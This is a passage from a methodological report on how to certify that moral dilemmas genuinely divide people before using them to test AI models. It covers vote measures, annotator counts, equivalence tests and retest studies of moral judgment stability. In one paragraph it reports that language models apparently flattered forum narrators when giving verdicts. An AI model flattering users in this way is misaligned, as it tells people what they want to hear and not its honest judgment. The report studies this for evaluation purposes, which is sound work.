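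The published results from these 40 million decisions are average effects of attributes, so they don't show how evenly people split on any particular dilemma. For example, the probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing the old, averaged over everything else that varied. Since one group always survives, the young were spared about 74.5 percent of the time.

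As with the kappa on the DailyDilemmas sample, very different collections could produce that average. If every dilemma that pits young against old divided people 74.5 to 25.5, none would pass the 70 percent rule. If half of them divided people evenly and the other half divided them 99 to 1, half would be contested. An average effect near zero doesn't show that individual dilemmas are contested either. Visitors only slightly preferred staying on course to swerving, but almost all of them could still have chosen to swerve when that saved five people and to stay on course when that saved another five.

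The averages come from an experiment designed to separate the influence of each attribute. It does that well, but it makes single dilemmas hard to certify because the site generated most scenarios by combining characters at random, which spread the decisions over a huge number of different cases. To find how votes split on a particular dilemma, an evaluator would have to go back to the individual decisions, group the identical scenarios and see which had enough votes.

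A mass survey can measure splits directly if it shows everyone the same text. In a later study on the same website, *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues used three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. About four-fifths of respondents approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. About half approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, so this pool of respondents was split almost evenly on the footbridge version.

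The Moral Machine's respondents were an unusual group, however. They found the site through news stories and social media and stayed because they enjoyed it. Those who answered its background questions were disproportionately young, male and university-educated. The huge sample makes the margin of error tiny, but only for estimates about the kind of person who visits the site. The site also didn't let people answer "I don't know".

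### Dilemmas normed by psychologists

Psychologists have used sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge case for decades, and some have published norms, which record how people typically respond to each dilemma. These norms are the closest existing thing to a list of dilemmas with known splits.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) labelled dilemmas "high-conflict" or "low-conflict" in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*. They compared six patients who had damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Each person answered yes or no when asked whether they would do something harmful. In a low-conflict dilemma, a parent considers abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In a high-conflict one, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing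 a group of people in hiding. The patients were more willing than the others to do harm, but only in the high-conflict dilemmas.

A dilemma counted as low-conflict if the comparison groups answered it unanimously and as high-conflict otherwise. This rule is good at finding clear-cut cases but weak at finding contested ones. Even if 95 percent of people agree on a dilemma, a group of 12 will include at least one dissenter about 46 percent of the time, so the dilemma could be labeled high-conflict. An evaluator who uses the label should check the actual percentages.

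"Conflict" is also ambiguous here, because psychologists often use it for a struggle inside one person, who might feel torn and answer slowly. Everyone could feel torn about a dilemma and still choose the same answer.

Later sets have more items and more systematic norms. *A New Set of Moral Dilemmas* (Lotto, Manfrinati and Sarlo, 2014) contains 60 dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In half of them the death is a side effect of saving the others, as when someone diverts the trolley, and in the other half it is the means of saving them, as in the footbridge case. The paper reports judgments, decision times and emotional reactions from 120 participants. People tend to accept killing as a side effect and reject it as a means, so the items most likely to be contested are those that depart from this pattern.

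*Moral Judgment Reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier studies. It standardised the wording and varied four factors: whether the killer uses personal force, whether the killer benefits, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the death is intended. In the validation study, 43 students answered on a seven-point scale. The average answers are hard to use for certification, because a mean of 4 could come from a group split evenly between people who would certainly act and people who certainly wouldn't, or from one in which everybody chose the middle of the scale.

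The main strength of these sets is control. The items share a format, any two differ in a known factor, and participants answer without seeing one another's views. The items are also much graver than most forum posts. But the samples are small, students are overrepresented, and nearly all the items involve the same conflict, between saving more lives and not killing, so they offer almost nothing to an evaluator interested in how a model weighs honesty against kindness.

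Christensen and colleagues published their dilemmas in six languages, including English, but their norms apply to the Spanish version. An English-speaking evaluator who cites those norms assumes that English speakers would divide the same way over a translated text.

### Old votes or a new survey

Old votes are easy to get, and some dilemmas have hundreds of them. But they record how a particular pool of people answered a particular question about a particular text, and evaluators nearly always change at least one of these. They shorten the story, ask "what should you do?" instead of "who was wrong?", or move the scene from a family to an office.

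The Moral Dilemma Dataset shows that rewording a post can considerably change models' verdicts. Russo and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the commenters' on posts where more than 90 percent of commenters agreed. On the original posts, the models came close to the commenters when the commenters sided with the narrator, but were much further off when the commenters condemned the narrator. On the rewritten posts, this difference nearly disappeared. The researchers think the models had been flattering the narrator and that a neutral retelling made this less likely. If so, a retelling might also change how people vote, because it removes some of the pleading that human readers respond to.

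Public votes can also compromise the test. Developers train language models on large amounts of Reddit, so a model may have seen both a post and its verdict. The human split is still real, but a model that has memorized the verdict may repeat it without weighing the dilemma, and the evaluator will then mistake recall for a preference. The trolley problem and its variants are at least as exposed, because books and articles have discussed them for decades.

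This risk was one reason why Russo and colleagues rewrote and filtered their posts. But GPT-4o-mini checked for the style of the forum, which doesn't show whether a model remembers a thread. A model might not recognise where a rewritten story came from and still be influenced by having trained on the original. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also noted that the posts were newer than the training data of the GPT models they used. That was a good safeguard at the time, but the posts date from 2024, and developers have trained many models since then.

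A new survey on the exact wording avoids the mismatch. Annotators read the same text as the model, answer the same question and don't see each other's answers. The evaluator can also keep the results private until the test is over. The main objection is cost. The earlier estimate of about $2,500 for 100 judgments on each of 100 dilemmas assumed one minute per judgment. Forum posts are about 400 words long, and most people need around two minutes just to read that much, so full-length stories would cost at least twice as much.

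The sensible compromise is to use old votes to choose candidates and new votes to certify them. The evaluator should expect some candidates to fail, even if the wording hasn't changed. If a pool of annotators divides 80 to 20 on a dilemma, eight random votes, the median number in Scruples, will split 4 to 4 or 5 to 3 about one time in five, making the dilemma look contested. Choosing the most evenly split items from a large collection selects many that look contested only by chance. The new survey must therefore count only new votes, because including the old ones would bias the total toward an even split.

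## Measuring the split, choosing a threshold and counting annotators

An evaluator can easily measure how evenly new votes on a dilemma split, but must use judgment to choose a cutoff. The hard part is collecting enough votes to show that the dilemma meets the cutoff, because most existing datasets have too few annotators per dilemma.

### Measures for two options

Let p be the share of annotators who choose the first of two options. The consensus score is the larger of p and 1 − p. Researchers also use entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit when annotators divide evenly. Pairwise disagreement, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that two annotators picked at random chose different options, and it runs from 0 to 0.5.

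| Split | Consensus score | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 80/20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

All three measures rank two-option dilemmas in the same order, so the evaluator can convert a cutoff on one into a cutoff on another. For example, allowing neither option more than 70 percent of the votes is equivalent to requiring an entropy of at least 0.88 bits or a pairwise disagreement of at least 0.42. But entropy barely changes between an even split and a 60 to 40 one, and pairwise disagreement changes only slightly more. A minimum of 0.9 bits allows a 68 to 32 split, even though it is close to the maximum of 1 bit. The consensus score is better for stating a threshold because readers can see at once which splits it allows.

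The consensus score can overstate agreement in small samples, though. It always takes the larger side, so if the pool is evenly divided, chance can only push the score up. Ten annotators from such a pool will score 0.62 on average, and 100 will score 0.54. Pairwise disagreement avoids this problem if the evaluator counts actual pairs of annotators. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, and in a 5 to 5 vote 25 of those pairs disagree. Over many samples, this proportion averages to the pool's true value, however small the samples are, so it suits comparisons between whole collections with different numbers of votes.

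With three or more options, the share of votes for the most popular option can stay the same while entropy changes. A 50-25-25 split has the same top share as a 50-50 split, but its entropy is 1.5 bits instead of 1. An evaluator who keeps all five forum verdicts should therefore report the count for each verdict, not only the top share.

### Ratings on a scale

Some surveys ask annotators to rate an action, say from 1 (certainly wrong) to 7 (certainly right). As with the seven-point norms from Christensen and colleagues, the same average can result from two opposed groups or from annotators clustered in the middle. Variance, the usual measure of spread, only partly helps distinguish these cases. The four invented groups below all have an average of 4.

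| Ratings | Variance | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 3, half at 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal numbers at every point | 4 | 0.16 |
| Half at 2, half at 6 | 4 | 0.50 |

Variance can be the same for a group spread evenly over the scale and for one clustered near both ends. The last column distinguishes them by giving the chance that, of two annotators picked at random, one chose 1 or 2 and the other chose 6 or 7. To calculate it, the evaluator multiplies the share at the low end by the share at the high end and doubles the result. If nobody chooses 3, 4 or 5, this is the same as pairwise disagreement.

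The cutoffs for the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so the evaluator should set them before looking at the ratings and publish the count at every point. With several dozen ratings per dilemma, the evaluator can also check whether two bell curves fit better than one, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did. But that method can also find two peaks on the same side of the scale, when some annotators think an action is wrong and others think it is very wrong.

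### Why kappa cannot certify a dilemma

Papers often summarise annotator agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if every annotator picked answers at random, with each answer as likely as it is in the whole dataset.

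Fleiss' kappa can't measure how evenly annotators split on a single dilemma. Ten annotators who divide 5 to 5 have an observed agreement of 0.44 and a chance agreement of 0.50, so kappa is −0.11. If they divide 9 to 1, the figures are 0.80 and 0.82, and kappa is again −0.11. With n annotators and one dilemma, kappa always equals −1/(n − 1), except when the vote is unanimous and kappa is undefined. The split cancels out because the same votes determine both observed and chance agreement.

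Kappa is informative over a whole dataset, but a low value doesn't mean that the dilemmas are contested. Kappa is about 0 if the pool divides evenly on every dilemma. It is also about 0 if the pool favours the first option by 90 to 10 on every dilemma, because chance agreement is then as high as observed agreement. If the evaluator swaps the order of the options in half of those lopsided dilemmas, kappa rises to 0.64, though nobody's opinion has changed. This matters when the dilemmas don't all share the same pair of labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because the order of the options is then arbitrary.

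*BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search tools for engineering drawings, shows the same effect in real ratings. Two pairs of raters agreed on the relevance of search results 76.7 and 77.2 percent of the time, but their values of Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version, were 0.51 and 0.36. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 52 percent for the first pair and 64 percent for the second. The pairs differed mainly in how they spread their answers over the labels.

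As with the DailyDilemmas sample, a single figure for a dataset does not show which items divided people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored how correct a chatbot's answers to students were. They were unanimous on 55.8 percent of 43 answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can give credit for near misses on an ordered scale, was 0.69. Neither figure identifies the 19 answers on which the raters disagreed.

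That loss can be serious. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on several factors, and only about 27 percent of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, but the pooled figure does not show this.

### Thresholds in use

Researchers have drawn the line between agreement and disagreement in very different places.

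| Rule | Used by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Five bands of consensus score, each 0.1 wide | *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | To see how well models match human votes at each level of consensus |
| Agreement between 40 and 60 percent | Hendrycks and colleagues | To test whether models detect disagreement |
| A minority of 30 to 50 percent | Chen and colleagues | To choose controversial stories for an experiment |
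| Any dissent in the comparison groups | Koenigs and colleagues | To label dilemmas "high-conflict" in a study of brain damage |
| Any dissent among four annotators | Homayounirad and colleagues | To flag texts as subjective |

None of these rules is based on a theory of when a moral question is open. The numerical ones use round numbers that suited the study, and most would need some adjustment before an evaluator could use them for certification.

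The bands in the Moral Dilemma Dataset are narrow for the number of votes behind them, so the band assigned to any one dilemma is unreliable. If a dilemma's true consensus score is 0.65, the middle of a band, 32 random votes will put it in that band only about 42 percent of the time. Misplaced dilemmas matter less when researchers compare averages across hundreds of dilemmas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the average gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that found an action acceptable rose to about 30 percentage points on the most divided dilemmas. Two independent samples of 32 votes from one evenly divided pool would differ by about 10 points on average, so chance explains some of that gap but probably not most of it.

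Hendrycks and colleagues compared their divided posts with clear-cut ones and left out everything in between. That makes sense for a test of whether models can tell the two kinds apart, but an evaluator certifying dilemmas has to decide what to do with a 65 to 35 split. Their vote counts are also less reliable than they look, because they added each comment's upvotes to the total for its verdict, so one popular comment could supply most of the votes on its side. The usual margins of error don't apply to such totals.

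Even within ETHICS, the rules for keeping an example varied by task. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a character trait only if all three workers agreed on it, but kept a ranking of how pleasant situations are if a majority of seven workers agreed with each comparison. They had practical reasons to vary the rule, but the variation shows that "enough agreement" has no fixed meaning.

The choice of limit should depend on how the evaluator will use the dilemma. At the 70 percent limit, one side can be more than twice as large as the other, and a model that picks the majority option may only have learned what most people think. A 60 percent limit makes this explanation less plausible but excludes many dilemmas on which people plainly disagree. It seems sensible to choose one limit in advance and also report how many dilemmas would pass the other. Neither limit guarantees that each subgroup of the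 annotator pool is closely divided.

### What a handful of votes can show

Many annotation projects collect three to five labels per item. With three annotators, a dilemma that splits the annotator pool 90 to 10 produces a 2 to 1 vote 27 percent of the time (3 × 0.9 × 0.1), while an evenly split dilemma produces one 75 percent of the time. A 2 to 1 vote is some evidence of a close split, but how strong that evidence is depends on the mix of dilemmas in the collection.

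In an invented collection of 1,000 dilemmas, 200 divide the annotator pool evenly and 800 divide it 90 to 10. If three annotators judge each dilemma, about 150 of the even ones and 216 of the lopsided ones will get a 2 to 1 vote. Only 41 percent of the divided votes then come from even dilemmas. The table extends this example to more annotators, and to a collection in which the lopsided dilemmas divide the pool 80 to 20.

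| Annotators | Vote that counts as close | Truly even, if the rest are 90/10 | Truly even, if the rest are 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 41% | 28% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 66% | 38% |
| 10 | 6 to 4 or closer | 93% | 58% |

Ten annotators look sufficient when all the other dilemmas are nearly unanimous, but they are much less useful when the collection contains many moderately lopsided dilemmas, which is probably the more realistic case.

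Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion without assuming anything about the rest of the collection. A 95 percent interval contains all the true shares that the vote doesn't rule out at the 5 percent level. For a 5 to 5 vote, it runs from about 19 to 81 percent, so the vote is compatible with a pool in which four-fifths of people favor the same answer. The interval narrows to about 32 to 68 percent for a 16 to 16 vote, and to about 40 to 60 percent for a 50 to 50 vote among 100 annotators. These figures assume that the annotators were sampled randomly from the pool and voted independently.

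### Testing for a near-even split

A vote that doesn't differ significantly from 50 to 50 doesn't show that a dilemma is contested, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. In an evenly divided pool, five annotators will all choose the same option 6.25 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent limit for significance. No vote by five people can therefore reject an even split, so this test would count the pedestrian case as contested even if all five would brake.

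The shortcut certifies a dilemma when the vote does not differ significantly from an even split, so a divisive dilemma becomes harder to certify as annotators are added. With 1,000 annotators, a vote of 540 to 460 differs significantly from an even split and the dilemma fails, although few people would call that question settled. With a tiny sample, almost any dilemma passes because the test can rarely detect a difference.

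An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the evaluator who wants to call the dilemma contested. The evaluator chooses a band that counts as close to even, such as 40 to 60 percent, and starts by assuming that the true share lies outside it. One test checks whether the vote would be surprising if the true share were 40 percent or less, and another checks whether it would be surprising if the share were 60 percent or more. The dilemma passes only if both results are significant at the 5 percent level. Because the true share can't be both too low and too high, the chance of wrongly certifying a dilemma outside the band is at most 5 percent.

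The test needs a lot of annotators. To have an 80 percent chance of certifying a dilemma that really is even, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 214.

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single vote in an evenly divided pool, and 0.10 is the distance from the centre of the band to its edge. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent error rate, and 1.282 allows a 10 percent chance of failing on each side, or 20 percent in total. With 214 annotators, the dilemma passes if each option gets between 98 and 116 votes. With fewer than about 75 annotators, even an evenly split vote can't pass.

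The number of annotators needed depends heavily on how wide the band is and how close the true split is to its edge. The table uses the same approximation and the same 80 percent chance of success.

| True split | Annotators needed, 40 to 60 percent band | Annotators needed, 30 to 70 percent band |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 214 | 54 |
| 55/45 | 612 | 68 |
| 60/40 | Cannot reliably pass | 148 |

This is a good argument for the wider band, which is the same as the 70 percent rule. At 25 cents per judgment, the rate assumed for the DailyDilemmas estimate, 54 annotators cost about $14 per dilemma and 214 cost about $54. Few dilemmas will split annotators exactly evenly, so 100 annotators is a reasonable number for the 70 percent rule. For a dilemma to pass, the more popular option can then get at most 61 votes.

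The invented 55-to-45 vote on the tuition question comfortably passes that rule but would fail the stricter one. If 60 percent of the pool found it acceptable not to pay, 100 annotators would still cast 55 or fewer votes for that answer about 18 percent of the time, so the vote doesn't rule out a true share of 60 percent.

Researchers who plan ratings often use a different formula, Spearman–Brown, which calls for far fewer people. It predicts how reliable the average of k ratings will be from the correlation between two individual raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks people to rate the creativity of drawings by AI systems, uses it to aim for a reliability of 0.75. *PainterBench* cites a correlation of 0.39 from an earlier set of drawings, and at that correlation five raters per drawing would be enough.

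That formula is fine for ranking drawings, where the average ratings need to separate good ones from bad ones, but it would be misleading for dilemmas. If every dilemma in a set were evenly divided, knowing one annotator's answers would not help to predict another's, and the correlation would be zero. The formula would then give an infinite number of raters, although a few hundred could certify each dilemma.

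Samples of the necessary size are unusual, but Lourie and colleagues collected labels from 1,000 additional Mechanical Turk workers for 20 of the randomly matched action pairs in Scruples. They wanted to know whether a few underlying traits could explain people's answers, and found that a simple model left much of the variation unexplained. With 1,000 votes on a pair, the margin of error is only about three percentage points.

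### Using the rest of the collection

The equivalence test controls how often an evaluator will be wrong in the long run. Most people instead want to know the probability that a particular dilemma is close to even. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible split was before the vote.

A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, so before any votes the share has a 20 percent probability of falling between 40 and 60 percent. A 5 to 5 vote raises this probability to about 51 percent, and a 50 to 50 vote among 100 annotators raises it to about 96 percent.

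A uniform prior is rarely realistic, because most collections contain more dilemmas of some kinds than others. Lourie and colleagues instead estimate the prior from the votes on all the items. Their method, the Dirichlet-multinomial model, assumes that for each item, some true share of the pool would choose each answer. These shares vary from item to item according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of proportions that add up to one. The recorded votes are random draws from the item's shares. They find the Dirichlet parameters that make all the recorded votes most likely, and combine that prior with the votes on each item.

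With two options, the prior has two parameters, which act like votes cast in advance. Suppose they are 8 and 2 for some collection, meaning that people typically favour the first option by about four to one. If a dilemma in that collection gets a 5 to 5 vote, adding the parameters to the votes gives 13 and 7, so the estimated split is 65 to 35. The probability that the true share lies between 40 and 60 percent is about 30 percent, compared with 51 percent under the uniform prior. An even vote is less convincing when evenly split dilemmas are rare in the collection.

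An estimate of the split needs to keep the whole range of possible splits, not just the average. Lourie and colleagues note that a prediction of 0.5 can mean either a 50 percent chance that everyone chooses an option or certainty that half of people choose it. The dilemma is contested only in the second case.

An evaluator should check the model's assumptions, including that annotators vote independently and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to how people voted. Both are doubtful for the forum behind Scruples, although it shows other people's comments below the reply form, which may reduce their influence on votes.

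The shape of the prior may be a bigger problem. With two options, a Dirichlet distribution can peak in the middle or at one or both ends, but not in the middle and at the ends at once. A dataset that mixes clear-cut dilemmas in both directions with a cluster of evenly split ones needs all three peaks. Lourie and colleagues tested what happens when a single Dirichlet is the wrong assumption by simulating data from a mixture of them. Their estimates of the best score any predictor could achieve on the whole dataset were off by only about 1 percent. But errors on individual items can cancel out in such an estimate, so the result doesn't show that the model is safe for certifying one dilemma.

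Even with ten votes per dilemma, this approach gives a sensible estimate of how many dilemmas in a collection are contested, and a ranking of which ones are worth further votes.

### Choosing the most divided dilemmas

Picking the most evenly divided dilemmas after a few new votes carries the same risk as picking them from old forum votes, because some will look close only by chance. If the annotator pool divides 80 to 20 on a dilemma, ten annotators drawn at random from it will split 6 to 4 or closer 12 percent of the time.

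In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate dilemmas, the annotator pool is evenly split on 100 and divided 80 to 20 on the other 900. The evaluator collects ten votes on each dilemma and keeps those that split 6 to 4 or closer. About 66 of the even dilemmas and 108 of the lopsided ones meet this threshold, so more than 60 percent of the selected dilemmas are not contested, even though their votes look close.

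A second vote with new annotators removes nearly all of these mistakes. If 54 new annotators judge each of the 174 remaining dilemmas under the 70 percent rule, almost none of the dilemmas that split 80 to 20 will pass, while about four-fifths of the evenly split ones will. The evaluator gets roughly 50 certified dilemmas. The two rounds together take about 19,400 judgments, compared with 54,000 if every candidate went through the full test.

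The first round throws away about a third of the even dilemmas. Keeping dilemmas with 7 to 3 votes would save most of these, but it would also let through nearly a third of the lopsided ones and make the second round more expensive. The stricter screen is probably better when candidates are easy to generate.

Even after a fresh vote, the 5 percent error rate applies to each dilemma, not to the list as a whole. If an evaluator tests 400 dilemmas whose true split is exactly 70 to 30, up to about 20 will pass by chance. The evaluator also has to fix the number of annotators in advance, because adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the vote passes gives each dilemma many chances to pass and raises the true error rate above 5 percent.

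### More dilemmas or more annotators

Every extra annotator on one dilemma uses money that could have paid for another dilemma. Recent research on AI benchmarks has studied this trade-off, but mostly to learn how to divide a fixed number of ratings so that a comparison between two models gives the same result when repeated.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used patterns from real datasets to simulate answers from a large pool of human raters, a model that answered exactly like the humans, and a model with added errors. They then checked how many items and how many ratings per item it took to detect that the first model was better. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. When the total number of ratings was fixed, using as many as 100 per item could make the comparison more reliable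 than spreading them over more items. They note that earlier work on training data had instead favoured a single label on each of many items.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on every dataset they tested for at least one measure of performance. The smallest sufficient totals almost always included more than ten ratings per item. Measures that use the full distribution of answers gained the most from extra raters, which matters here because a split is a distribution of answers.

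These results suggest that five annotators per item is too low a default, but they don't determine how many an evaluator needs to certify a dilemma. Errors on individual items matter less in a comparison of two models because they average out over the benchmark, whereas a certificate for one dilemma depends only on that dilemma's votes. If an evaluator spreads 10,000 judgments over 1,000 dilemmas, each gets ten votes and none can pass the 70 percent rule, since even a perfectly even vote needs about 20 annotators to pass. With 100 dilemmas, each gets 100 votes, and almost every truly even dilemma will pass. Spreading the votes thinly makes sense only for a first screening or for estimating how common contested dilemmas are.

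Most simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person, but when the same people judge many dilemmas, one unusually strict annotator can affect every item they see. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. When they took account of who gave each rating, the evidence for the better model weakened. For one measure based on the distribution of answers, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100.

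The effect was larger for a collection of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. When the researchers accounted for the batches, the total number of ratings required rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures. The best number of ratings per comment still varied a great deal. For simple accuracy against the majority label, it was one, because rating more comments helped more than collecting extra ratings on each.

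Using one panel for all the dilemmas doesn't invalidate the certification test on any single dilemma, provided that the panel is a random sample of the pool. But the panel's errors on related dilemmas will tend to go in the same direction. If a panel of 100 happens to include too many people who put family first, it may misjudge the tuition question and every other dilemma about family duty in the same way. Recruiting a new panel for each dilemma avoids this but costs more and makes it harder to see whether the same people keep dissenting. A workable compromise is to use several panels and give related dilemmas to different ones. The evaluator should also publish an anonymous annotator identifier with each vote, so that others can check how much the results depend on particular annotators. Pandita and colleagues found that few datasets include such identifiers.

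## Separating firm opposing views from indifference and guessing

Suppose two pools of people judge the tuition question. In the first, half the people always find it acceptable not to pay, and the other half never do. In the second, nobody has a view and everyone picks an answer at random. An evaluator who draws 100 annotators from either pool will probably get a vote close to 50 to 50.

An evaluator can't distinguish the two pools by taking one forced-choice vote from each annotator, however many annotators take part. In both pools, a randomly chosen annotator has a 50 percent chance of answering "acceptable", and the annotators answer independently, so every possible vote count is as likely in one pool as in the other. Both pools would pass the 70 percent rule. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to question the same people again or let them show how firmly they hold their view.

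### Asking the same people twice

Let q be the chance that a particular person chooses option A on any one occasion. It is 1 for someone who always chooses A, 0 for someone who always chooses B and 0.5 for someone who tosses a coin. The average of q across the pool is p, the share that an ordinary vote estimates. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), and it has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

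The first part, Var(q), measures how much leanings differ from person to person. The second part, the average of q(1 − q) over the pool, measures how much each person wavers. When the vote is even, the two parts add up to 0.25. In the pool with two camps, all of that comes from differences between people, while in the pool of guessers, all of it comes from wavering.

Retest agreement, the share of annotators who repeat their answer when the evaluator asks again, gives an estimate of the wavering. A person chooses A twice with probability q² and B twice with probability (1 − q)², which add up to 1 − 2q(1 − q). If r is the retest agreement for the whole pool, then r = 1 − 2E[q(1 − q)], so

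E[q(1 − q)] = (1 − r) / 2

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given q, as if the person decided afresh each time with the same leaning.

For example, if annotators split evenly and 80 percent repeat their answer in the second round, wavering accounts for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.25. Stable differences between people account for the other 0.15, or 60 percent. With 100 annotators in both rounds, the margin of error on that 60 percent is about 16 percentage points.

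Comparing two kinds of disagreement gives the same figure. In this example, annotators contradict themselves 20 percent of the time and two different annotators contradict each other 50 percent of the time, so the stable share is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 60 percent. The comparison matters because retest agreement can be high on a lopsided dilemma even when annotators answer at random. If every annotator chose A at random with a 90 percent chance, 82 percent of them would repeat their answer, but the stable share would be zero.

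A stable share of 60 percent can arise even if nobody has completely firm views. The figures would be the same whether 30 percent of people always chose A, 30 percent always chose B and the rest tossed a coin, or half the pool chose A 89 percent of the time and the other half chose it 11 percent of the time. More rounds can separate these cases. After ten rounds, about 60 percent of the first pool would have given the same answer every time, compared with about 30 percent of the second.

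*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to labelling in general. Its model distinguishes errors caused by a hard item, by an annotator's lasting traits and by passing conditions such as tiredness. In the paper's example, an annotator without medical knowledge labels two true claims twice, calling the one about vitamin D false both times and the one about Venus false only once. A single round could have recorded a mistake on each claim, which would have hidden this difference. On a moral dilemma, a lasting difference between annotators need not be a mistake, and the paper extends its model to tasks where each annotator has their own true answer.

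### When two rounds mislead

The estimate goes wrong if annotators remember their first answer. Suppose everyone guesses in the first round, and half of them remember and repeat their guess in the second. Retest agreement will be 75 percent, and the formula will attribute half of the variance to stable differences that don't exist.

Real changes of mind cause the opposite error. If everyone has a firm view but one person in ten switches sides for good between the rounds, the formula counts a fifth of the variance as wavering.

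A third round helps detect changes of mind. If people's answers are independent given q, half of those who switched between the first two rounds will switch back in the third, on average, whatever their leanings. If they have changed their minds for good, none of them will. It is harder to detect whether people remember their earlier answers, so researchers usually try to disguise the repeated questions.

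### How stable moral judgments are

In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could sacrifice one person to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

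On average across the six dilemmas, 14 percent of participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8 to 20 percent. About 11 percent more moved onto or off the midpoint. Over half of participants changed sides on at least one dilemma.

The results also show why retest agreement has to be interpreted alongside how evenly people split. Only 8 percent changed sides on Transplant, presumably the well-known case in which a surgeon could kill one person to give organs to five. That was the lowest figure of the six cases, but the correlation between the two rounds of ratings was just 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the footbridge case, where 10 percent changed sides. Most people probably reject the surgeon's plan firmly, so few cross the midpoint even if their ratings change.

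The average correlation over the six dilemmas was 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in 2017, but Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across five dilemmas, and averaging cancels out some of the wavering. Judgments of any single dilemma in their study were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the participants a third time, about a week later, to check whether some had changed sides because they had thought of a better argument. People who had revised a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of revising it again, which looks more like wavering than a lasting change of mind. Only 16 percent of participants reported that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19 percent of the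 revisions between the first two rounds.

The average correlation rose to 0.74 between the second and third rounds. Participants may have been settling on a view or beginning to remember their answers. The less careful ones may also have dropped out.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of the two studies ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice per session, with the patients sometimes swapped on the screen and their features in a different order. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis.

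Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, and at least 99 percent of answers favoured the same patient. The other three were designed to be controversial. In the most evenly divided pair, patient A was underweight, would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years for a transplant. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Patient A got 53 percent of the choices.

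Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 percent. It averaged at least 99 percent on each easy pair and 86 to 88 percent on the controversial ones. One can estimate retest agreement, which is a different measure, from the published average and standard deviation of stability. For the most evenly divided pair, retest agreement comes to about 80 percent, so stable differences between people made up about 60 percent of the variance. Both figures are close to those in the worked example. The stable share was slightly lower for the other two controversial pairs.

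On the most evenly divided pair, 15 of just over 50 participants never changed their choice, and 15 more chose the same patient at least 90 percent of the time. Only eight had a stability below 70 percent, as someone tossing a coin usually would. Most participants therefore had a leaning that they usually followed. These leanings must have been split between the two patients, because otherwise one would have received far more than 53 percent of the choices.

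However, the roughly 900 answers on that pair came from only 52 people, so the margin of error on the 53 percent is about 11 points. Of the three controversial pairs, only this one would pass the 70 percent rule, since the other two split 63 to 37 and 72 to 28.

In a smaller study in the same paper, with 19 participants, the researchers designed three pairs of patients to be controversial, but for two of the pairs at least 75 percent of answers favoured the same patient. A dilemma writer's own judgment can therefore be a poor guide to whether people will disagree.

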